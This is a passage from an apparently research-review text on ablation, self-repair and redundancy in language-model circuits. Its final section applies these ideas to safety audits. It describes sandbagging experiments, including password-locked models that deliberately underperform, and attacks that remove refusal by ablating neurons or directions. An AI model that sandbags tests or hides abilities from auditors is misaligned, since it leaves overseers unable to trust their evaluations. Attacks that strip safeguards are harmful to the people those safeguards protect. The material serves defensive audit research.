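One neuron in the Mistral model has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40, so it lowers the correct verdict's margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core's signal is gone, and by almost nothing when the signal is reversed. The rise from −0.79 to −0.39 would count as self-repair, although the neuron still lowers the margin. It starts to help only at about full reversal, and helps more at stronger doses. Other counterweights support the correct verdict even in the intact model, and support it more as the signal fades. The term "counterweight"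 therefore covers both suppressors that weaken and backups that contribute more.

The researchers tested 81 units downstream of the core, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a unit if its slope was reliably different from zero, which shows that the unit responds to the core but not that the response is linear.

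Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions against new measurements at ½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by about 9 percent of a unit's range and explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. A slight curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements better. The results favor a smooth, nearly proportional response over a sudden switch, but they don't establish that the response is exactly linear.

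The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, roughly the range of activations that natural statements produce. Outside that range, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units kept the same linear response. Many zero ablations fall outside the range, so the law cannot predict the size of the response to them.

Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small and the name task, and weakened the signal from two of the three name movers. Seven of ten later heads identified in earlier work followed the law, all as counterweights. Five of the seven were Wang and colleagues' backup heads, which suggests that these heads respond gradually rather than only after a failure. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response.

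The remaining head was a second suppressor with a curved response. The response became almost straight when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues had studied, so the curve came from one suppressor reacting to the other.

That copy-suppression head had by far the largest slope, −0.89, while the slopes of the five backup heads add up to about −0.31. This gives suppression a larger role than McDougall and colleagues did, but they counted only direct contributions to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues included effects that pass through later components.

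Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are unaffected by the signal in the intact model and respond only after an ablation. Such components could be hard to find, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Its method for finding backups is to remove the main components first and check which others then matter more. A counterweight could also pass that check, so passing it does not show whether a component switched on after the ablation or had been responding in proportion all along.

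### Proportional responses and cliffs

None of these studies tested whether self-repair causes the sudden drops in ablation curves. If the responses are close to proportional, it is reasonable to infer that they can lengthen a plateau but cannot cause a sudden drop on their own.

Suppose a model's logit difference starts at 3, and each head that an experimenter removes had been contributing 0.5. The table compares no response, a proportional response that restores 40 percent of each loss, and a response that restores 90 percent until it has supplied 2.7 logits and can supply no more:

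| Heads removed | No response | Proportional response | Response with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 8 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 12 | −3.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

With a proportional response, the logit difference reaches zero at the tenth removal instead of the sixth. It still declines in a straight line, but less steeply. Accuracy stays flat for longer and then drops as the logit difference crosses zero, but the pass mark creates that drop. The drop is also more gradual than it would be without self-repair, because questions start with different logit differences and a slower decline spreads their failures over more removals.

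A response with a limit can create a plateau followed by a steep decline, even in a continuous measure. In the table, each of the first six removals lowers the measure by 0.05, and each later one lowers it by 0.5. Responses run out in real networks too. In Pythia-410M, the suppressors had released almost everything by the time Gupta and colleagues had ablated ten retrieval heads, and this release amounted to about a quarter of the intact logit difference. If the logit difference began to fall faster at that point, that would be direct evidence that an exhausted response can steepen an ablation curve.

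Continued ablation can also remove the components that respond to earlier ablations. Each removal then takes away both what the component was contributing and what it could have added later, so the damage grows faster than the number of components removed. This can happen even if no single component has a threshold.

Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the first three did little damage, but removing the fourth made the model collapse. This pattern needs some nonlinear explanation, because the damage would have been spread far more evenly if the surviving components had compensated in proportion to each loss. Even if their ability to compensate had just run out, that would explain the collapse only if the fourth neuron's own contribution was very large, or if its loss caused later components to fail as well.

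## Experiments that separate substitutes from necessary steps

An ablation curve measures performance over one sequence of removals, so it can't show how the removed components depended on one another. Researchers can test this by removing components separately and together, and by restoring single components to a damaged network.

### OR, AND and additive pairs

Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, and the model performs a task to the extent that the third component is active. In an OR pair, either A or B is enough to activate the third component fully. In an AND pair, the third component needs both to activate. In an additive pair, A and B each supply half of its activity.

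| Pair | Remove A | Remove A and B | Remove both, then restore A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | No loss | Complete loss | Full recovery |
| AND | Complete loss | Complete loss | No recovery |
| Additive | Half lost | Complete loss | Half recovered |

Removing components one at a time makes it look as if neither member of an OR pair matters, and restoring them one at a time has the same effect for an AND pair. The network fails the task in all three cases when both components are removed, so joint removal is informative only alongside the results of removing each component alone.

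Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built such pairs from a tiny transformer with two attention heads. For the OR and AND pairs, each head outputs 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. If x is the sum of the two outputs, the next component computes one of these functions:

OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

AND: max(0, x − 1)

With both heads working, x is 2 and both functions give 1. With one head working, x is 1, so OR still gives 1 but AND gives 0. The heads are identical under OR and AND, so only the next component's response to their sum determines whether they are substitutes or necessary steps.

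### Corrupting and restoring interventions

To restore a component, a researcher needs a record of its output when the model gives the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe how to get one by using two similar prompts. For example, a model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, saves every component's output, and can then test a component in two ways:

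- In a corrupting intervention, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the component's output with the one from the Louvre prompt. If "Rome" becomes less likely, the model needed the original output.
- In a restoring intervention, the researcher runs the Louvre prompt but inserts the component's output from the Colosseum prompt. If "Rome" becomes the answer, that output was sufficient to bring it back.

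Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising. Noising is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen prompt. Both noising and denoising test only information that differs between the prompts.

In a network with only two components, A and B, restoring A after corrupting both leaves the network in the same state as corrupting B alone. In a full model the two experiments differ, because restoring one component leaves hundreds of others with corrupted values.

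A successful restoration can also be misleading. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting either makes the model fail, so both are necessary. But restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved output already includes the head's result. The neuron is the last step in the chain and doesn't substitute for the head.

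### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues used both interventions to study circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. They tested edges, the links that carry one component's output to another, and called each group of edges entering the same component a gate. Their two corollaries extend the table above to whole circuits:

- Corrupting interventions can find all the edges of AND and additive gates, but not all the edges of OR gates. Restoring interventions can find all the edges of OR and additive gates, but not all the edges of AND gates.
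- The smallest circuit that fully reproduces the model's behavior on its own contains every AND and additive edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and additive edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

The second corollary explains why removing a circuit may not stop a behavior, even if the circuit reproduces that behavior perfectly. If a model has two substitute routes to an answer, a circuit containing one of them works by itself, but removing that circuit leaves the other route intact.

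Chen and colleagues sorted the edges by running each search twice, once with corrupting interventions and once with restoring ones. They labelled an edge AND if only the corrupting search found it, OR if only the restoring search found it, and additive if both did. This avoids testing every combination of edges.

The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the corrupting list is much longer, it includes additive edges that the restoring list leaves out, and the method labels them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two lists about the same length. But if the lists are exactly the same length, the method always finds equal numbers of AND and OR edges, in any model, because the additive edges are on both lists.

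Greedy searches, which permanently discard an edge if removing it has little effect, also cause the rule to mislabel one edge of an OR pair. Such a search discards the first edge it tests, which makes the second necessary, so it keeps the second. The restoring search finds both edges, so the second edge is on both lists and the rule labels it additive.

Chen and colleagues checked the gate labels in GPT-2 small on the name task by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For additive gates, removing two did much more than removing one. The single-edge results are weak confirmation, because the corrupting search had already selected edges by the effect of corrupting them. The two-edge results for AND and additive gates are better evidence.

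Heads whose functions researchers had already identified provide a more independent check. OR gates almost always combined edges from heads with the same function, as expected of substitutes, while AND gates usually combined edges from heads with different functions, as expected of necessary steps.

Removing circuits found by the combined search also did more damage than removing circuits of equal size found by corrupting alone. This held on the name task and two others, one about the order of dates and one about grammatical agreement. The combined search's circuits also varied less between runs. On the name task, with 1,000 edges per circuit, two runs of a method called EdgePruning differed by about 90 more edges on average with corrupting alone than with the combined search. A search that uses corrupting alone can keep different substitutes depending on its random starting values.

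The proportions of the three gates varied so much between search methods that they are weak evidence about the model itself. A greedy method called ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive edges. EAP, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, found few OR edges. EdgePruning found few AND or OR edges and far more additive ones. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to how the methods select edges. For example, EdgePruning favors edges with large individual effects, and the edges of an AND gate share a single effect. Additive gates contributed most to the output under every method.

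### Components that fit none of the three types

Backup heads act almost like an OR gate, but they usually compensate for only part of a removed head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that removing the original head alone can therefore often reveal its role, although it makes the head look less important than it is.

Other components have additive effects on one measure but look like an OR gate on another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about pictures that contradict what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads promoted the answer from training. Ablating all 21 changed the model's answer on some questions, and on 85.5 percent of those, no single ablation changed it. Yet single ablations reduced the score margin of the answer from training by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The heads made separate contributions that together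 exceeded what the answer required, so removing one usually left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B, the corresponding share was only 35.3 percent, and one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

Two components can also cancel each other out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with three components that combine by exclusive-or, where two equal inputs cancel. The first component supplies the right answer, and the other two supply identical copies of an irrelevant value. Removing either copy makes the output wrong because nothing cancels the remaining one. Removing both makes the output right again. A researcher who tested only single removals would conclude that all three components were necessary.

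Conversely, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* warns that a head may look redundant only because other heads are suppressing it.

### Pairwise interactions

Researchers can summarize the results for a pair in one number, the interaction:

interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B.

For an OR pair, the joint loss minus the two separate losses is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For an AND pair it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because removing the second component does no further harm. For an additive pair it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

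Papers use different signs and names for this quantity. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) starts from the performance that components achieve instead of the performance lost when they are removed. This reverses the sign, so redundancy is negative and synergy, in which components achieve more together than separately, is positive.

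*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) subtracts losses, as in the formula above, but also uses "redundancy" for a negative result. It reports that ablating attention heads and selected MLP units together in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, had an effect about 24 percent smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Substitutes would produce a joint effect larger than the sum. A smaller joint effect could mean that the components are two steps in the same chain, or that the first ablation lowered the score so much that it had little room to fall further. The result is a single measurement that nobody has replicated.

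*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the same pattern for larger groups of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. Ablating the five strongest heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of a model's ability to predict repeated text. In the four models where these five mattered on their own, the damage from ablating them and the damage from separately ablating the rest of a larger group added up to more than the damage from ablating the whole group at once. The two parts therefore do not behave like an OR pair, even though the paper describes them as overlapping. Ablating the five heads had the smallest effect in GPT-2 Large, which the paper attributes to compensation.

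Some heads that affect safety-relevant behavior may also be near-substitutes. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated pairs of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It describes three of these heads as backups that can substitute for one another. But two of the three had the strongest effects on sycophancy in their layer when zeroed alone, so they can't be perfect substitutes.

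### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each component a share of the whole network's performance. Start with every component removed and add them back one at a time. A component's contribution is the increase in performance when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average of this increase over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)].

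Here S is the set of components restored before component i, and v is the network's performance with only the listed components working. Reversing each order turns restorations into removals, so the Shapley value is also the average drop in performance when a component is removed, taken over every possible ablation order.

In an OR pair, whichever component returns first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. In an AND pair, the second component to return gets all the credit, and each value is again 0.5:

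| Pair | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Shapley values show that both members of an OR pair matter, which single removals miss, but they can't separate substitutes from necessary steps. That requires measuring the interaction between the two components, A and B. In a larger network, Kaufman and colleagues average this interaction over the possible states of the other components. They treat A and B as one unit, calculate its Shapley value, and subtract A's value with B removed and B's value with A removed.

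### Multiple lesions in networks with known workings

Neuroscientists developed these methods because single brain lesions can be misleading, and they tested them on small artificial networks whose workings they could check. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a network by hand from ten neurons, some of which could substitute for each other. Single lesions missed the importance of neurons 4, 5 and 6, which were involved in the redundancy. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to neuron 9, which had no effect on performance.

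Their own method gives each neuron i a contribution cᵢ and predicts performance from the sum over the intact neurons:

predicted performance = f(sum of cᵢ over intact neurons).

The method fits the contributions and the curve f to the results of lesion experiments. The researchers used 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, removing few neurons in some and nearly all in others. The heavy lesions act like restoring interventions because they show what a few neurons can do alone. The method identified the importance of all ten neurons, and its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated with actual performance at 0.9978.

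But a single sum cannot describe every network. Suppose a task needs A or B, and also C or D. The network can do the task with A and C but not with A and B, so C must contribute more than B. It can also do the task with B and D but not with C and D, so B must contribute more than C. No set of contributions can satisfy both conditions.

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) again predicted the effects of multiple lesions much better than was possible from single lesions, this time in networks that had evolved to control simulated agents. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values, and *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the approach to networks of up to 100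 elements.

Kaufman and colleagues applied it to genes that help yeast survive ultraviolet damage. They had measured 21 of the 32 ways to disable five genes, predicted the rest, and simplified the results to this formula:

survival = R × (0.26V + 0.17D + 0.12E + 0.20VD + 0.15VE + 0.10DE).

Each letter is 1 if the gene works and 0 if it doesn't. (The fifth gene contributed too little to include.) Survival is 1 when all four genes work. Losing V reduces it to 0.39, and losing R, the gene *RAD18*, reduces it to zero. In a formula like this, a bottleneck is a factor that multiplies every other term.

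### When a second lesion repairs the first

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) studied a 19-neuron network evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing the link from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than removing any other single link. But removing neuron 0, along with that link and ten others, had little effect.

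The network takes no action in the game when neuron 0 is its most active output. One link from an input neuron excites neuron 0, and a link from neuron 0 to itself restrains it. Removing the restraining link makes neuron 0 dominate, so the player stops moving and firing. If the exciting link is removed as well, neuron 0 no longer dominates and the score recovers. Neurologists have seen similar recoveries in animals and people after a second brain lesion, a phenomenon called the Sprague effect.

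This pair fits none of the three types. If normal play counts as 1 and a frozen player as 0, removing the restraining link causes a loss of 1, while removing the exciting link or both links causes no loss. The interaction is −1, the same as for an AND pair, even though removing both links is harmless here. Researchers should therefore report the separate and joint losses as well as the interaction.

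In this simplified version, the restraining link has a Shapley value of 0.5 and the exciting link has one of −0.5. The signs match those that Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated in the real network. They also found neuron 0 to be the most important by this measure, and concluded that single lesions had given biased results. But the two methods measure different things, because a single lesion removes one part from the intact network, while a Shapley value averages that part's effect over many networks that are already badly damaged.

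### Shapley values in a large language model

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts in Mixtral by sampling 1,000 orderings of the experts, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. They ranked the experts by their contribution to simple arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, where it normally scored about 65 percent. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 percent. Removing a single high-ranked expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

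They suggest that the low-ranked experts may be redundant or that the others may compensate for their loss. But they did not measure interactions, and an expert with a low Shapley value could be either idle or one of many substitutes. Forty perfect substitutes would each have a value of only 0.025, even if the task were impossible without at least one of them.

In one early layer, removing seven of the eight experts caused no significant drop in average performance over arithmetic, language and factual tasks. Removing only the eighth lowered accuracy by 16 percent, so the other seven can't fully replace it.

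Training also affects how concentrated a function is. In a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalized large weights, but only to 50 percent if it had not.

### The cost of finding substitutes

Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. These are the numbers for a network with 1,000 components:

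| Components removed together | Possible sets | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 6 days |
| 3 | about 166 million | 5 years |
| 4 | about 41 billion | 1,300 years |

If four of the components are substitutes for one another, only one of the 41 billion sets of four contains all of them. Removing larger random sets finds them much faster. A random half of the network includes all four about once in 16 trials, because each has about a one-in-two chance of being in it.

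When a trial stops the function, the researcher can list the 500 removed components and find the shortest section from the top of the list whose removal still stops it. A binary search takes about nine tests, and the last component in that section is one of the four. The researcher keeps that component removed and searches the components above it the same way. Finding all four takes about 36 tests, provided that removing more components never restores the function.

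However, removing half of the network may destroy the whole model, and the researcher would then learn nothing about the four substitutes from the failure. Smaller removals are safer but need more trials. On average, removing all four substitutes together takes about 125 trials when each trial removes 30 percent of the components, 640 when it removes 20 percent, and 10,600 when it removes 10 percent. In each trial, the researcher also has to check that the model can still do other tasks.

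Restoring components instead of ablating them can avoid this search. If a corrupted prompt disables all four substitutes but leaves the rest of the model working, restoring any one of them brings the answer back. Testing all 1,000 components one at a time would then find all four. The method fails if the function also needs another component that the prompt has corrupted, because restoring one substitute would not be enough.

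Hadad and colleagues prove that cut sets and working circuits determine each other, as long as adding components never breaks a working circuit. Every working circuit shares at least one component with every cut set. If a task needs C and either A or B, the minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}, so the smallest working circuits are {A, C} and {B, C}.

Finding the smallest circuit this way is an NP-complete problem, and no known method always solves such problems quickly. In their experiments on small image networks, Hadad and colleagues searched only for cut sets of at most three components, so they could not have found a minimal set of four substitutes.

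### Predictions of the three explanations

Comparisons between removal and restoration are clearest when both use the same pair of prompts. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared zeroing a circuit in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with restoring the same circuit using values from another prompt. The measured effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852 in all five cases. Because one method used zeros and the other used values from a real prompt, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the replacement values.

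Even conclusions about which components are sufficient can depend on the values that replace the others. Hadad and colleagues searched for working circuits in four image networks by replacing everything outside each circuit with zeros or averages. Depending on the network and method, only 33 to 63 percent of these circuits were certain to keep working across the whole range of replacement values tested.

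The table shows what each explanation of a sudden drop predicts when researchers change the experiment. In the last row, they restore one component just after the drop. The last column covers drops caused by setting activations to zero or by scoring with a pass mark. The four critical neurons in each of two Llama models fit the redundancy column individually and the bottleneck column as a group.

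| Change to the experiment | Redundancy | Bottleneck | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different order | The drop comes when the last substitute goes, wherever that falls in the order | The drop comes when the bottleneck goes, even if it goes first | The drop moves or becomes gradual, and no fixed set of components explains it |
| Mean or best constant instead of zero | The drop remains if the task needs information that only the substitutes carry | The drop remains if the task needs information that only the bottleneck carries | The drop shrinks or disappears if zeroing caused it, but may remain if a pass mark did |
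| Joint removal | Removing all the substitutes does far more damage than the separate losses add up to | Removing other components as well does little more damage than removing the bottleneck alone | With a continuous measure and a suitable replacement value, the damage is close to the sum of the separate losses |
| Restoration of one component | Any one of the substitutes restores most of the performance | Only the bottleneck restores it | A constant works as well as the component's real output, or any component with a similar contribution lifts the score back above the pass mark |

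## What ablation can show in a safety audit

In a safety audit, researchers test whether a model is likely to cause harm. They can ablate parts of the model to see whether a safeguard, such as its refusal of harmful requests, still works. They can also use ablation to look for the parts that produce unwanted behavior, such as a tendency to hide an ability.

### Three audit questions

Auditors may want to know whether a component contributes to a behavior, whether it is the only one that does, and how much damage the behavior can take before it fails. Each question needs a different experiment:

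| Audit question | Ablation result that bears on it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the component contribute? | Removing it changes the behavior more than removing comparable components does | If nothing changes, the component may be unused or may have substitutes |
| Is it the only one that does? | If removing it alone stops the behavior, nothing else can take its place; if the behavior survives, joint removals can reveal the substitutes | Other components may be necessary steps as well |
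| How much damage can the behavior take? | Ablation curves for many random orders and for the most damaging order found | A smaller set of components might stop the behavior sooner |

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests only when MLP block C and at least one of attention heads A and B work. Removing A alone doesn't affect the refusals, even though A contributes to them, because B still works. Removing C alone stops the refusals despite the redundancy between the heads, because no other component can replace C. This doesn't mean C produces the refusals by itself, since the model also needs A or B.

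Ablation results usually give only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set of components whose removal stops a behavior. To get a lower limit, auditors have to test every set up to some size, which is rarely practical beyond two or three components.

### Redundancy in safeguards and in hidden mechanisms

Suppose a behavior continues as long as any component that can produce it survives, and random damage removes each component independently with a probability of 10 percent. The behavior stops with a probability of 10 percent if there is one such component, 1 percent if there are two, and 0.1 percent if there are three. Redundancy therefore lowers the risk of losing a safeguard such as refusal, but it equally lowers an auditor's chance of stopping a hidden tendency to deceive with a random ablation.

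If removing a head leaves refusal intact, the auditor learns that the safeguard survives the loss of that head. But if the model still deceives after a head is removed, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in deception. An auditor who tests every head one at a time and finds no effect may even conclude that the model has no mechanism for deception.

When auditors do not know how many substitutes exist, the cautious assumption is that a safeguard has few and a hidden mechanism has many. They cannot safely infer the number from a model's size either. Self-repair on the name task was weaker in larger models, so single ablations may miss less in those models, but nobody has shown this for deception or refusal.

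### Deliberate underperformance in tests

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Its score then understates what it can do, which matters most when the test measures a dangerous ability. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes inside four models when a prompt gives them a reason to answer incorrectly. The models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, and their weights were the same with and without this incentive.

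They drew one graph for honest answers and one for sandbagging, with attention heads as nodes. For each of 400 questions, they recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt. They then measured how strongly the outputs of heads i and j varied together across the questions:

Sᵢⱼ = −½ × sum of log(1 − ρᵣ²).

Each ρᵣ is a correlation between a combination of numbers in one head's output and a matching combination in the other's. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the score, and one of 0.9 adds 0.83. The strongest 25 percent of pairs of heads became links. Linked heads behave alike but may not exchange any information.

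Niyigaba and colleagues used honest answers to a separate set of questions to group the heads into communities with many internal links. For each head, they measured the links to its own community as a share of all the links it could have. The average share fell under sandbagging in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of finding communities, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed the average by at most 0.24 points. In two of the models, they also tried prompts that asked for random answers, refusals or careful reasoning, among others, and these changed it by at most 0.21 points.

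Both graphs keep the same number of links, so the links missing from within communities must now connect heads in different communities. In Mistral-24B, under one of the four methods, about 28 percent of links were inside communities when the model answered honestly and 24 percent when it sandbagged. The network reorganized its activity rather than losing connections in the way percolation theory describes.

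The researchers then zeroed the heads that had lost the most links within their communities, only at the last token of the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Model and test | Sandbagging, intact | Random heads zeroed | Selected heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.3 | 22.4 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-24B, ARC | 16.5 | 14.1 | 60.5 |
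| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.3 | 27.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC | 17.8 | 16.9 | 81.5 |

On ARC, the intact models scored below chance, so they were avoiding right answers. Scrambling their choices could raise their scores to about 25 percent but could not explain scores of 60 or 80 percent. In a test of Mistral-24B on all 13,228 MMLU questions, the gain was smaller, at 12 to 18 points depending on how the researchers measured similarity between heads.

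Three controls test simpler explanations. Ablating random heads from the whole model tests whether any ablation would help. Ablating random heads from the same layers tests whether only the layer matters, and ablating heads with similar numbers of links tests whether being well connected is enough. In all 16 combinations, ablating the selected heads recovered more than the average of 20 draws from each control, though a comparison with the best of the 20 draws would have been stricter. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. In the two models checked, the selected heads had outputs at least as large as those of other heads in their layers, so they were not simply idle.

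These results show that the selected heads, as a group, contribute to prompted sandbagging. Recovery grew as the researchers removed more heads, but they did not test which heads were needed or whether any could replace another. They also say they have not established a causal relationship between the graphs and sandbagging.

Tests of prompted sandbagging don't cover the hardest case, a model that learned in training to underperform. In these tests, the reason to underperform is written in the prompt, and zeroing heads at the prompt's last token may only keep that text from influencing the answer. If the model had learned to underperform in training, there would be no such text to block. The method also needs a sample of honest behavior for comparison. If a model sandbagged in every test, both of an auditor's graphs would show sandbagging.

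Niyigaba and colleagues came closer to this case with models that other researchers had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Because an auditor would not know the password, the team created the honest condition by starting the model's reply with words that committed it to the right answer. In four such models, adding the ablation to this technique, or to five worked examples, raised accuracy by at most 1.35 points. Across nine models trained to sandbag, choosing heads from the graphs worked better than choosing those whose activity changed most, by 50 points in one model and 32 in another, but by less than 4 in six others.

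If an ablation raises a test score well above guessing, the auditor has good evidence of an ability that the original score missed. If the score stays low, the ability may be absent, or the mechanism that suppresses it may still be working.

### Training that spreads safety behavior

Safety behavior can depend heavily on a small share of a model's components. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, restored 90 percent of safety performance by intervening on about 5 percent of the neurons. In a model with 350,000 neurons, that would be 17,500 neurons, so dependence described as "concentrated" can be much less extreme than in the models that collapse after losing three or four.

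Several groups have tried to spread refusal over more components by training models to refuse while some components are switched off. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, switched off a random half of the attention heads when training on harmful requests. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, switched off 8,000 neurons that contributed strongly to refusal, along with a random 15 percent of the others. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, also switched off the neurons that mattered most, but updated the list of those neurons every 200 training steps.

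In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) worked with directions, which are fixed patterns of activity across the whole residual stream. In each of ten training rounds, their model had to learn to refuse without any of the directions that its refusals had relied on so far.

The results come from different kinds of attack, so the rows of this table are not comparable with one another. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals:

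| Study | Attack | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Four jailbreaks, four models | 38–100% | 0–21% |
| Xie and colleagues | Damage to neurons, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 3% |
| Gao and colleagues | Damage to neurons, three models | 81–89% | 2–4% |
| Coalson and Hong | Six jailbreaks, average of five models | 28% | 1.6% |

These figures show that the trained models are more robust, but not that redundancy is the reason. Coalson and Hong compared their method with four others, including one that trains the model to resist harmful changes to its internal activity without requiring separate routes to refusal. With that method, 2.1 percent of answers were harmful, and the 0.44-point difference from their own method was not statistically significant.

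Ablation gives more direct evidence. As Huang and colleagues removed more heads, harmful answers increased much more gradually in the trained models than in the originals. Training may have spread the safeguard over more heads, or it may have changed how the heads work, making the ranking worse at finding the ones that matter. Removing heads in random order from both versions would help to distinguish these explanations. Xie and colleagues report that refusal survived two rounds of removal, each targeting the neurons that were most important at that point, which is harder to explain by an outdated ranking.

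Lists of important neurons go out of date during training. When Gao and colleagues replaced their updated list with one fixed in advance, harmful answers under the same attack rose from 4 to 29 percent. They suggest that training moved the safeguard to different neurons, so the fixed list no longer matched them.

#### Several triggers without a backup

Coalson and Hong also ran a joint removal test that distinguishes real redundancy from apparent redundancy. They compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one that had learned to refuse with all the earlier directions blocked at once and one that had learned to refuse with only the latest direction blocked. In both versions, they identified ten directions, several of which could each make the model refuse harmless requests when strengthened.

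When the researchers removed all ten directions, the first version gave harmful answers to 1 percent of harmful requests and the second to 97 percent. Each version therefore had several possible triggers for refusal, but only the first could still refuse without them. Harmful answers in the second version rose steadily as the researchers removed more directions, so the directions look more like contributions that add up than like perfect substitutes.

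The 1 percent result shows that something outside the first version's ten directions can still produce refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds of training may have produced a mechanism that is not a single direction. The result does not mean that the first version has ten working backups, because five of its ten directions were hardly active on harmful requests.

A safeguard can also be redundant at one level but not at another. When Xie and colleagues attacked a direction in their models instead of individual neurons, the training reduced harmful answers only from 299 to 289 out of 313 in Qwen2.5-7B, but from 133 to 17 in Llama-3.2-3B. A likely explanation for the Qwen result is that many neurons can replace one another but all contribute to the same direction, which remains a bottleneck. An auditor who removed only neurons would have called that safeguard redundant.

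Gao and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee as well, but it does not describe redundancy. They assume that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons independently with probability α, and that exploiting any one of them is enough:

P = 1 − (1 − α)^s.

With α at 0.1, the attack succeeds 65 percent of the time against ten neurons and 88 percent of the time against twenty. More safety neurons make this model weaker. The guarantee comes from assuming that training lowers s by protecting some of them. If the neurons were true substitutes, an attacker would have to defeat them all, and the probability of success would be α^s, or one in ten billion for ten neurons.

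#### What the training costs

The losses in general ability were mostly small. In Huang and colleagues' models, the largest was 2.5 points on one benchmark. Xie and colleagues' models lost nothing on the language benchmarks, though the training changed about three quarters of the weights in one model. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen on a task and on safety at the same time, its accuracy on GSM8K was 58 percent, compared with 65 percent without the safety training.

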